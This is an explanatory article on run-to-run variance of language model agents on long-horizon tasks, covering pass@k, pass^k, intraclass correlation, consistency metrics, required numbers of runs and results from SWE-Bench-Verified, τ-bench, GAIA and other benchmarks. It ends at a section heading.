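# Run-to-run variance of language model agents on long-horizon tasks

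## What changes when the same agent runs the same task again

A language model agent is a program in which a language model issues a command, sees the result and chooses the next command, repeating this until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. When the same agent runs the same task again with the same settings, it often takes different actions, and on some tasks it succeeds once and fails once. Researchers call this run-to-run variance. Long-horizon tasks need many dependent steps or take a skilled person hours, so two attempts can diverge at many points. Attempts that diverge can still reach the same result, so more divergence doesn't necessarily make results harder to predict.

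Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, followed one such pair of attempts token by token (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step). The task came from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues in open-source Python software, in which automated tests check the agent's change to the code. The agent had to add a method to Paginator, a class in the website framework Django that divides a long list into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. The model was Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, a setting at which it should always produce its most probable token and so repeat itself exactly.

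Two runs of the same task produced identical text for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then looked only in `django/core/paginator.py`, a path the model had assumed. That was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and the run failed. The second run searched the whole `django/core/` directory. The agent then examined the structure of the code more carefully, put the method in the right place and passed.

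Bjarnason and colleagues present the case as a small difference that grew into opposite results. The order of events fits that account, but one pair of runs cannot establish it. Whatever made the runs diverge at token 94 could also have changed the output at any later token, and the error that caused the failure, a badly placed insertion, came after the search. If the agent solved this task in 20% of runs regardless of what it produced at token 94, one run would still pass and the other fail in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of independent pairs. A proper test would restart the agent many times from each of the two wordings and compare the success rates.

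### The parts of a run

Bjarnason and colleagues use "agent" to mean a model together with its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, passes back results and ends the run. The scaffold in the Django case was nano-agent, a minimal program they wrote that provides tools such as a command line and allows at most 500 tool calls. Devstral-2, a model trained for coding, solved 63.5% of the benchmark with nano-agent and 34.9% with another scaffold, R2E-Gym, so it makes sense to count the same model in a new scaffold as a new agent.

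A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start; other papers call it a trial, a rollout or an episode. A step is one cycle of model output, action and result within the run. At step *k* the model receives a context *C*ₖ, which holds everything so far, and produces an output *G*ₖ. The tools then return a result *R*ₖ. Both scaffolds in the study only ever add to the context, so the next step begins from

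*C*ₖ₊₁ = *C*ₖ ⊕ *G*ₖ ⊕ *R*ₖ

where ⊕ means joining one text to the end of another. The trajectory is the whole sequence, from the opening instructions to the last result:

τ = *C*₁ ⊕ *G*₁ ⊕ *R*₁ ⊕ *G*₂ ⊕ *R*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *G*ₖ ⊕ *R*ₖ

with *k* here standing for the final step. Each output becomes part of the input to every step after it, which is why a difference can last. It can travel through the model's own words, as when "search" and "check" led to different commands. It can also travel through the tools, because a search of one file and a search of a directory return different text, and an edit changes the files that later commands will read. Many scaffolds in commercial use shorten or summarise old context as a run goes on. Bjarnason and colleagues left those out, so their results do not show whether summarising removes such differences or adds new ones.

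The same dependence holds between one token and the next. For each position the model computes a score *z* for every token it could produce, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text the model uses to compute the next set of scores. If only two tokens were possible and their scores were 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token would come up 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and picks the token with the highest score. In the Django case, "search" and "check" presumably had almost equal scores, so a tiny numerical change was enough to change which one scored higher.

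Users cannot always control the temperature. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that users cannot set it for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the parameter, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A temperature above 0 also does not guarantee variety. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran Gemini 3 Pro at 0.7 and got identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs, until changing a second sampling setting made the runs vary.

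### Text, actions and outcome

Two runs can differ in their text, actions or outcome, and a difference in one does not necessarily lead to a difference in another.

An agent's text differs almost every time it repeats a task. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten runs each at temperature 1.0, with tools such as email, calendars and contacts. The closing messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. One task was to schedule a half-hour design review with Bob for 2pm on March 2. Two runs that create the same calendar entry but confirm it in different words differ only in text, which doesn't matter to the user.

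Whether two runs took the same actions, meaning the commands an agent issues, depends on how detailed the comparison is. Yagubyan separates the choice of tool from the arguments that go with it, such as a search phrase or a date. Runs that look up "Alice" and "alice" use different arguments, but they get the same contact if the lookup ignores capitals. *GraphACM* (2026), which proposes a way to measure consistency, criticizes exact matching of whole action sequences because it counts two runs as different even if one only contains a single extra action.

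Different actions often lead to the same result. Mehta had four models answer 200 HotpotQA questions ten times each. Each question needs facts from two articles, which an agent can read in either order and still give the same answer. For 38% of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B followed at least four different action sequences in its ten runs and its most common answer was still right. For the other three models, this happened on about 8% to 14% of the questions. Judging these runs by their actions alone would make their answers seem far less predictable than they were.

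The outcome of a run is the state of affairs when it ends, which may differ from what the agent reports. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent finishes by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A task flips when it passes in one run and fails in another under identical settings. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between two sets of first attempts by one coding model at temperature 0. Partial-credit benchmarks can show larger swings than pass/fail results suggest. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

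Grading can also turn a difference in wording into a difference in outcome. Mehta's grader accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. It rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". If one run had written the ampersand and another the word, the first would have passed and the second failed, although the agent knew the answer both times. Under a stricter rule that required an exact match, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 81.5% to 43.6%.

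### Where the randomness comes from

At any temperature above 0, runs differ because the software draws each token at random. Even at temperature 0, numerical differences remain because the number of requests a server processes together changes with its load, which changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison, 2025). Tools and websites may return different results on the second run, for instance because a page has changed or a call has timed out. In benchmarks such as τ-bench, a language model simulates the customer, and its replies vary just as the agent's do. When a language model does the scoring, the grading varies too, which Anthropic lists among the weaknesses of such graders.

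Most of these sources of variation cannot explain why the two runs in the Django case differed at token 94. The temperature was 0, the task had no simulated user, and automated tests did the grading. The agent had not yet issued its first command, so no tool had returned anything. The remaining explanation is numerical differences, but these were present for the rest of both runs too, which is the reason to doubt that token 94 alone determined the result.

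Studies differ in how many of these sources they leave in place, so their figures are not directly comparable. Yagubyan used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models and the systems serving them. Real tools can vary too, and Yagubyan warns that agents in actual use may therefore be less consistent than the measurements suggest. Experiments that change one source and hold the others fixed could measure how much each contributes.

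### Why the variation matters

Run-to-run variance limits how small a difference between two agents a single run can reveal. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the entire benchmark ten times for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature, and the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They conclude that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be noise. Mehta simulated the effect on rankings by picking one run per question at random, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the draws, the four models ranked in a different order than they did over all runs. Much of that came from models with similar scores, as the two lowest were only 1.5 points apart, but published comparisons are often about as close.

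A stable total can also hide changes in which tasks the agent solves. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on compressing an agent's context, reports results for seven configurations, each run twice on the same 50 tasks. One solved 37 tasks in the first run and 39 in the second, losing three tasks and gaining five. Another went from 17 to 25 with nothing changed between runs, a gain large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a new method.

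Someone deploying an agent may only get one attempt, and mistakes may be hard to undo. Yagubyan gives the examples of a repeated run that sends an email twice or creates conflicting calendar entries. Errors that appear in only some runs are also hard to reproduce, which makes them hard to trace and fix. Rabanser and colleagues add that varying action sequences complicate audits and varying costs complicate budgets. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may work well as an assistant whose output a person reviews, but be unacceptable when it works unattended. Two common scores reflect this difference. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and it suits a user who can check results and try again. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed, and it suits a user who needs the agent to work every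 time.

An agent's first result on a task only partly predicts its result on a second run. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, repeated the runs of its two leading agents, one based on GPT and one on Claude, on 20 of its test worlds. The repeat had the same result as the first run in 62 of 80 cases, or 78%, whereas always guessing "solved" would have been right in 46. Agents solved the problem again in 34 of the 40 cases where the first run had solved it, and succeeded in 12 of the 40 where the first run had failed. The repeats also used new random noise in the test worlds, so some of the disagreement may come from the problems rather than the agents.

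Successful and failed runs of the same task also tend to follow different paths. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 runs per task on tasks where the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They reason that because every run of a task started from the same point, something along the way must decide the result. They trained simple classifiers on the actions and tool results from some runs of a task and tested them on the rest. Given one successful run and one failed run, the best classifier for each model and benchmark scored the successful run higher 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers saw complete runs, which made this easier than forecasting. A separate version of the method makes predictions during a run and abstains when its confidence is too low.

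## Metrics: pass@k, pass^k and measures of consistency

For a given agent, each task has a success probability *p*, the chance that one run succeeds. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, *c*/*n* is an estimate of *p*. The usual benchmark score, pass@1, is the average of *p* over all tasks, so it doesn't show how much *p* varies between them. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% may solve the same half of the tasks every time, or it may have a 50% chance on every task. The result of one run on a task helps predict the result of the next only in the first case.

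### At least one success, or all successes

If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and all *k* succeed with probability *p*ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of the first probability over the tasks, and pass^k is the average of the second. Both equal pass@1 when *k* is 1. As *k* grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent can solve at all, while pass^k falls towards the share it never fails.

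Pass@k comes from research on code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on 164 hand-written Python problems with automated tests. On three of the problems, a single attempt passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The probability that at least one of ten attempts passes would be nearly 1 on the first problem, 0.84 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The probability that all ten pass would be 0.35 on the first and nearly 0 on the other two.

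The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to make *k* attempts at each problem and count the problems with a success, but the result varies a lot from one set of attempts to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem and calculated pass@k from the number that passed. With C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

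pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. The four failed runs form 4 groups of three, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%. The six successful runs form 20 groups of three, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%.

Putting the measured success rate of 0.6 directly into the probability formulas gives different estimates, 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% for pass@3 and 0.6³ = 21.6% for pass^3. The counting estimates are correct on average, because any three different runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)³, and averaging over many groups doesn't change the expected value. Using the measured rate directly is equivalent to drawing three runs with replacement, so the same run can count more than once. This makes groups with only successes or only failures too common, so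 pass@k comes out too low and pass^k too high. Chen and colleagues found that the underestimate of pass@k did not fully disappear even with more than five times as many attempts as *k*.

Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best of *k* attempts. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick from 100 attempts. It solved 44.5% when the pick was instead the attempt with the model's highest average log-probability per token. Most of the gain depended on having the tests, so pass@k suits only work where someone can check the results and failed attempts do no harm. Pass@k also rewards variation. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, since more varied attempts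 are more likely to include a success.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for tasks such as issuing refunds, where an agent can't make five attempts and keep the best one.

### Why pass^k is not a power of pass@1

In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, using tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer from written instructions. A run passes if the final database matches the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the conversation's wording varied from run to run while the request stayed the same.

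GPT-4o, which had the best score of the models tested in 2024, succeeded in 61.2% of runs on the 115 retail tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its success probability *p* had been 0.612 on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or 2%. The measured value was about twelve times as high because *p* differed between tasks. An agent that always solves the same 61% of tasks and never solves the rest would have a pass^8 of 61%. Any spread in *p* raises pass^k above the *k*th power of pass@1, because the average of *p*ᵏ is then larger than the *k*th power of the average *p*. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each retail task and found that success rates varied widely between tasks.

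The 2% figure is the chance that an agent completes all of eight requests, each drawn at random from the retail tasks, while the 25% figure is the chance that it completes one randomly drawn request eight times in a row. A shop whose customers all want different things is closer to the 2% case, so pass^k can make an agent look safer for varied work than it is.

By the same figures, an agent that had succeeded at a task once had about a 41% chance (0.25/0.612) of succeeding in all of the next seven runs. If all tasks had been equally hard, the chance would have been 3%.

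Errors in a benchmark also affect pass^k. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced four of them to mistakes or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. Rabanser and colleagues later used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. If a task's answer key is wrong, the agent may fail every run whatever it does, which lowers pass^k but makes the agent look perfectly consistent on that task.

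### From single tasks to benchmark scores

The variation of a benchmark score from run to run depends on the same probabilities. The outcome of one run, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, has variance *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the agent always passes or always fails. Let *w* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, called the within-task variance. A score over *N* tasks is the average of *N* outcomes, and if these are independent of each other,

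variance of the score = *w* / *N*

Two runs of a task with pass probability *p* can disagree in two ways, pass then fail or fail then pass, and each has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The share of tasks that flip between two runs is therefore 2*w* on average, where *w* is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) across tasks. Since the variance of the score over *N* tasks is *w*/*N*, the flip rate is 2*N* times that variance, and readers can calculate it from a published standard deviation without task-level data.

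The third relation splits the total variance of outcomes. Let *m* be pass@1. A single run of a randomly chosen task passes with probability *m*, so its outcome has variance *m*(1 − *m*). If *b* is the variance of *p* across tasks, called the between-task variance, then

*m*(1 − *m*) = *w* + *b*

because *w* is the mean of *p* minus the mean of *p*², *b* is the mean of *p*² minus *m*², and the mean of *p*² cancels when the two are added. The mean of *p*² is also pass^2. So *b* is exactly the amount by which pass^2 exceeds the square of pass@1.

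Bjarnason and colleagues report ten runs of a coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the variance of the scores, 0.015² = 0.000225, by 500 gives a within-task variance *w* of 0.1125. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, so half of it lies within tasks and half between them. The flip rate, which is the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs, is 2 × 0.1125 = 22.5%, or about 112 tasks. Most of these gains and losses cancel, so the difference in total score between two runs has a standard deviation of only √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 points, or about 11 tasks.

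The flip rate estimate of 22.5% relies on a standard deviation from only ten runs, which is uncertain by about a quarter, but it can be checked against pass@5 and pass^5. The agent's pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, so five runs would include both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks. For one task, the chance of such a mixed result is 5*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is *p*(1 − *p*). Since *x* is never above 0.25, that chance is between 3.75*x* and 5*x*, which puts *w* between 0.075 and 0.100 and the flip rate between 15% and 20%. The two methods roughly agree, though 22.5% is probably a little high.

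Some studies instead report the share of tasks that ever change result, which grows with the number of runs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran three models ten times each at temperature 0 on 150 short tasks that required the correct tool call or calls. Only one task ever changed result for the most stable model, and three and four did for the other two. That one task is 0.7% of the total, but the standard deviation of the model's score, 0.21 points, implies that on average only 0.13% of tasks change result between two runs. Both figures are consistent with the task having a different result in just one of the ten runs. Because each task required only one response, these results are weak evidence of how stable the models would be on tasks with hundreds of steps.

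The audit also shows how easily these scales get mixed up. Chen, Qian and colleagues report that rewording the prompt caused a spread 11 to 58 times as large as rerunning it. But they measured the spread from rewording on single-task differences and the spread from rerunning on differences between 150-task averages. Averaging over 150 independent tasks shrinks a spread by a factor of √150, or about 12. On the same scale, the spread from rewording would be roughly 1 to 5 times as large as the spread from rerunning.

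### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-task share of the total variance, *b*/(*b* + *w*). It is 0 if every task has the same success probability and 1 if the agent either always passes or always fails each task. It equals the correlation, across tasks, between the outcomes of two runs. In the SWE-Bench-Verified example it is about 0.5. Doctors and psychologists have long used the ICC to check how well repeated measurements of the same person agree. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposed reporting it for agents.

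They ran most of their models 64 times per question on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, which require reasoning, calculation and tools. FRAMES tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents, and they sampled 50 of its questions. The last column of the table applies 2*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − ICC), which follows from the relations above, to their results for two models with web search.

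| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Flip rate between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 18% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 12% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher ICC on GAIA Level 3, the hardest level, as a large gain in consistency. Yet GPT-5 flipped between right and wrong answers about twice as often as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed almost every question, so its scores differed little between tasks. They note that a low ICC can mean either an inconsistent agent or tasks of similar difficulty. That ambiguity undermines their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. Whether a gain is real depends on its size compared with its standard error, which can't be calculated from the ICC alone.

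The ICC estimates also fell as the number of runs grew, from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64 for GPT-4o on Level 3. Most of this drop comes from the formula. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate *b* from the variance of the measured success rates, which still contain run-to-run noise that adds *w*/*n* to the estimate. If the true ICC is 0.30, the formula should give about 0.48 with two runs and 0.36 with eight; they got 0.43 and 0.34. Subtracting *w*/*n* from the estimate of *b* removes this bias. Without that correction, a study with few runs will make its agents look more repeatable than they are.

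Some of the within-task variance may not come from the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers and did not test whether it graded consistently. They also counted a run as wrong if it took longer than 120 seconds, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure.

### Consistency of outcomes, actions and resources

Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of an agent's outcomes, actions and resource use separately, running each task five times. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the measured success rate. In one of their examples, an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three runs and denies it in two. If approval is correct, *p̂* is 0.6 and the task scores 0.2² = 0.04. A task scores 1 if it always passes or always fails, so an agent that fails every run of every task has perfect outcome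 consistency.

If the true success probability *p* replaces the measured rate, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or 1 minus twice the flip rate. With only five runs, the measured score is too high on average. For example, a task with a success probability of 0.5 has a true score of 0. Five runs give zero or five successes with probability 2/32, for a score of 1; one or four with probability 10/32, for a score of 0.36; and two or three with probability 20/32, for a score of 0.04. The average score is therefore 0.2. In general, sampling noise adds an average of 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the score of a task with *n* runs. The SWE-Bench-Verified agent with a 22.5% flip rate has a true outcome consistency of 0.55 but would score 0.64 on average with five runs. Multiplying the score's distance from 1 by *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 5/4 for five runs, corrects this bias.

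Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. Two runs of an agent with a pass@1 of 5% disagree, on average, on at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of tasks, so the agent's outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.81. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% can score anywhere from 0 to 1. The measure therefore works best for comparing agents of similar accuracy. Readers also found a mistake in the formula in an early preprint of the paper, which the published version corrects, so scores from the preprint may be unreliable.

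Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of actions in two ways. Action-frequency consistency compares how often each type of action occurs. They calculate the share of each action type in each run, then compare pairs of runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no action types in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence. Action-order consistency compares the sequences of actions using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. They divide each distance by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the average from 1.

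Suppose one run searches, reads, edits and tests, and another reads, searches, edits and tests. Both runs use each action equally often, so action-frequency consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the four actions, so action-order consistency is 0.5. If the second run instead lists the files and then does what the first run did, the sequences differ by one insertion, and the scores are 0.89 for frequency and 0.8 for order. An extra action therefore lowers these scores only slightly, unlike an exact-match score.

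Both measures ignore arguments if the type of an action is just the name of the tool. The two runs in the Django case then count as starting with identical actions, because both searched through the command line. A high score on either measure therefore doesn't show that two runs looked at the same information.

Resource consistency covers quantities such as cost, time and the number of calls to outside services. For each one, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, then average these ratios and take exp(−average). They use only successful runs, so that runs that fail early don't count as low-resource runs. Their example is a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls in one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls in another. Over just these two runs, the ratios are 0.96 and 0.88 and the score is about 0.40, which is well above zero despite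 the fiftyfold difference in token use.

An overall consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally, after averaging the two action measures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving actions out where varied approaches are welcome, as in creative work. For prediction, it makes sense to keep all the parts separate, because agents with the same average can differ in how predictable their outcomes are. For example, an agent that reaches the same result by many routes can get the same average as one that follows a single route to varying results, but only the first has a predictable outcome.

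### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents each run a benchmark *n* times, and their single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between their average scores then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). At the usual 5% significance level, a difference counts as real if it is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. To detect a true improvement Δ in 80% of comparisons, Δ must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations. Solving for *n* gives

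*n* ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

With a σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent (2 × 2.1² = 8.8, rounded up), and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 (2 × 4.2² = 35.3). Bjarnason and colleagues derive the same formula and calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement in 95% of comparisons takes 15 runs.

The formula treats σ as known and the scores as normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues tested their scores for normality, and 11 of 12 sets passed, though with ten runs per set the test would detect only large departures. The uncertainty in σ matters more, because a 25% error in σ changes the required number of runs by about half.

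Smaller benchmarks need more runs. Since σ² is *w*/*N*, detecting a given difference takes the same total number of attempts on any benchmark with the same *w*. With a *w* of 0.1125, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,400 attempts per agent. That is 9 runs of 500 tasks, or 39 runs of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench if their outcomes vary as much between runs.

When each agent has been run only once, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. With a 22.5% flip rate, two identical agents would get different results on about 112 of 500 tasks. One agent would need to pass at least 22 more of these tasks than the other, a lead of 4.4 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

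Everything above concerns performance on a fixed set of tasks. Performance on other tasks of the same kind is less certain, because the benchmark might happen to contain unusually easy or hard ones. With *N* tasks and *n* runs per task, the variance of the average score is then *b*/*N* + *w*/(*Nn*), where *b* is the between-task variance and *w* is the within-task variance. Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs per task reduces only the second. In the SWE-Bench-Verified example, the standard error is 2.1 points with one run per task and 1.6 with ten, and it cannot fall below 1.5 however many runs are added. For a budget of 400 attempts and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

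The paper also gives a simpler formula that treats every attempt as a new task. For GPT-4o on the 53 questions of GAIA Level 1, with 64 runs each, this formula gives a margin of error of ±1.4 points. The margin in the paper's results table is ±8.7 points, which is consistent with the formula that separates the two kinds of variance.

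## Benchmark results over repeated runs

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each SWE-Bench-Verified task ten times with every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures. The 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens and made 1.88 million tool calls, about 31 per run.

DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks in the R2E-Gym scaffold. Devstral-2 is a separate model with 123 billion parameters. None of the three was trained with nano-agent.

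The table gives the results at the recommended temperatures (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2). Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread for any of them. The last column estimates the share of tasks that have different outcomes in two runs, calculated as the variance of the scores multiplied by 2 × 500.

| Model | Scaffold | Mean score | Standard deviation (points) | Estimated flip rate |
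|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 19.6% |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 10.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 22.5% |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 12.1% |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 22.5% |

The flip rates are rough because each comes from only ten scores, but other experiments on the same benchmark suggest a similar spread. Bjarnason and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which the median standard deviation was 1.2 points.

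This variation matters most when two agents have similar scores. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by only half a point, so a single run of each would put DeepSWE-preview ahead about 41% of the time. In nano-agent the lead is 32 points, and rerunning the benchmark would not reverse it. The benefit of DeepSWE-preview's extra training is also clear in R2E-Gym, where it scores 10.5 points more than Qwen3-32B, about five times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. The effect of a small change to an agent is much harder to judge, because Qwen3-32B's ten R2E-Gym scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% with nothing changed.

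The scaffold seems to affect consistency as well as accuracy. All three models had a lower standard deviation in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, and the same was true at temperature 0. If the scaffold made no difference, all six comparisons would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The two scaffolds differ in several ways, including their tools and their tool-call limits (500 in nano-agent, 100 in R2E-Gym), and the experiment does not show which difference is responsible.

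Over five runs, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the agent in the earlier SWE-Bench-Verified example, had mixed results on 37.4% of tasks, solving them in some runs and failing them in others. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five runs and 49.1% every time, so its results were mixed on 27.1%. The 27.1% implies a flip rate between 11% and 14%, which agrees with the estimate in the table.

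After solving a task once, Devstral-2 had a 77% chance (49.1/63.5) of solving it in all of the next four runs, compared with 45% (15.5/34.4) for DeepSWE-preview.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a gap of 37.4 percentage points between its best-case performance (pass@5) and its worst-case performance (pass^5). Bjarnason and colleagues summarise their results as best-to-worst gaps of up to 24.9 points, but that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which Devstral-2 had in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

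They also conclude from the five-run results that higher-performing models solve tasks more consistently. Devstral-2's scores in the second scaffold, R2E-Gym, complicate this conclusion, because it had almost the same average and the same standard deviation there as DeepSWE-preview, a much smaller model. If greater consistency were a property of the model, it should have carried over to R2E-Gym.

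### Steady averages and unstable tasks

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that the software company Explyt uses to test its coding assistant. It has 16 scenarios, many of them based on interviews with programmers about their recent work. A language model plays the user in two versions, one relaxed and one frustrated and sometimes rude, which gives 32 test cases. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of six measures. One is the pass rate on automated checks, such as running the project's tests. For the other five, a language model rates qualities such as tool use and how pleasant the assistant was to work with.

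Podivilov and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on all 32 cases. The overall score averaged 67.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But only 15 cases passed the automated checks in all five runs, and one failed in all five. The other 16 varied: three passed once, five passed twice, four passed three times and four passed four times. On average, 25.6% of cases had different results between two runs (the flip rate).

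The overall score was steady because it averages over many cases and several measures. A flip rate of 25.6% implies a within-task variance of 0.128, so the pass rate over 32 cases should have a standard deviation of √(0.128/32), or 6.3 points. The pass rate is one of six equally weighted measures, so its variation alone should give the overall score a standard deviation of about 1 point. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the score's variance to the automated checks, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.7 points, roughly close to this estimate.

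The paper describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable cases, but half of all cases varied between runs. The researchers chose GLM-5.1 because they expected a mid-range model to vary, so a stronger agent might have fewer unstable cases.

The benchmark's leaderboard mostly reports single runs. In Explyt's scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 81.2% of the automated checks and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 87.5%, a difference of two cases out of 32. If these agents vary about as much as GLM-5.1, a difference that small is weak evidence that either is better. Changing how a model is served may affect its score more than rerunning it. GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 overall on the company's own servers and 60.6 through the service OpenRouter, a gap of about seven standard deviations, although the second figure appears to come from a single run.

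Grading strictness also affects how unstable an agent can appear. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) asked models to produce commands and settings for particle physics software. Each task takes a single response, so the results do not show how an agent behaves over a long run. In one part of the study, they repeated requests five times and collected 250 responses in a structured data format. The grader passed 198 of these (79%), but only 101 (40%) would have passed if it had rejected responses with extra text or formatting around the data.

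The highest possible flip rate, 2*m*(1 − *m*) for a pass@1 of *m*, would rise from 33% to 48% under the stricter rule. Whether the actual flip rate would rise depends on how consistently each model adds the extra text.

### Fifty-two attempts at one task

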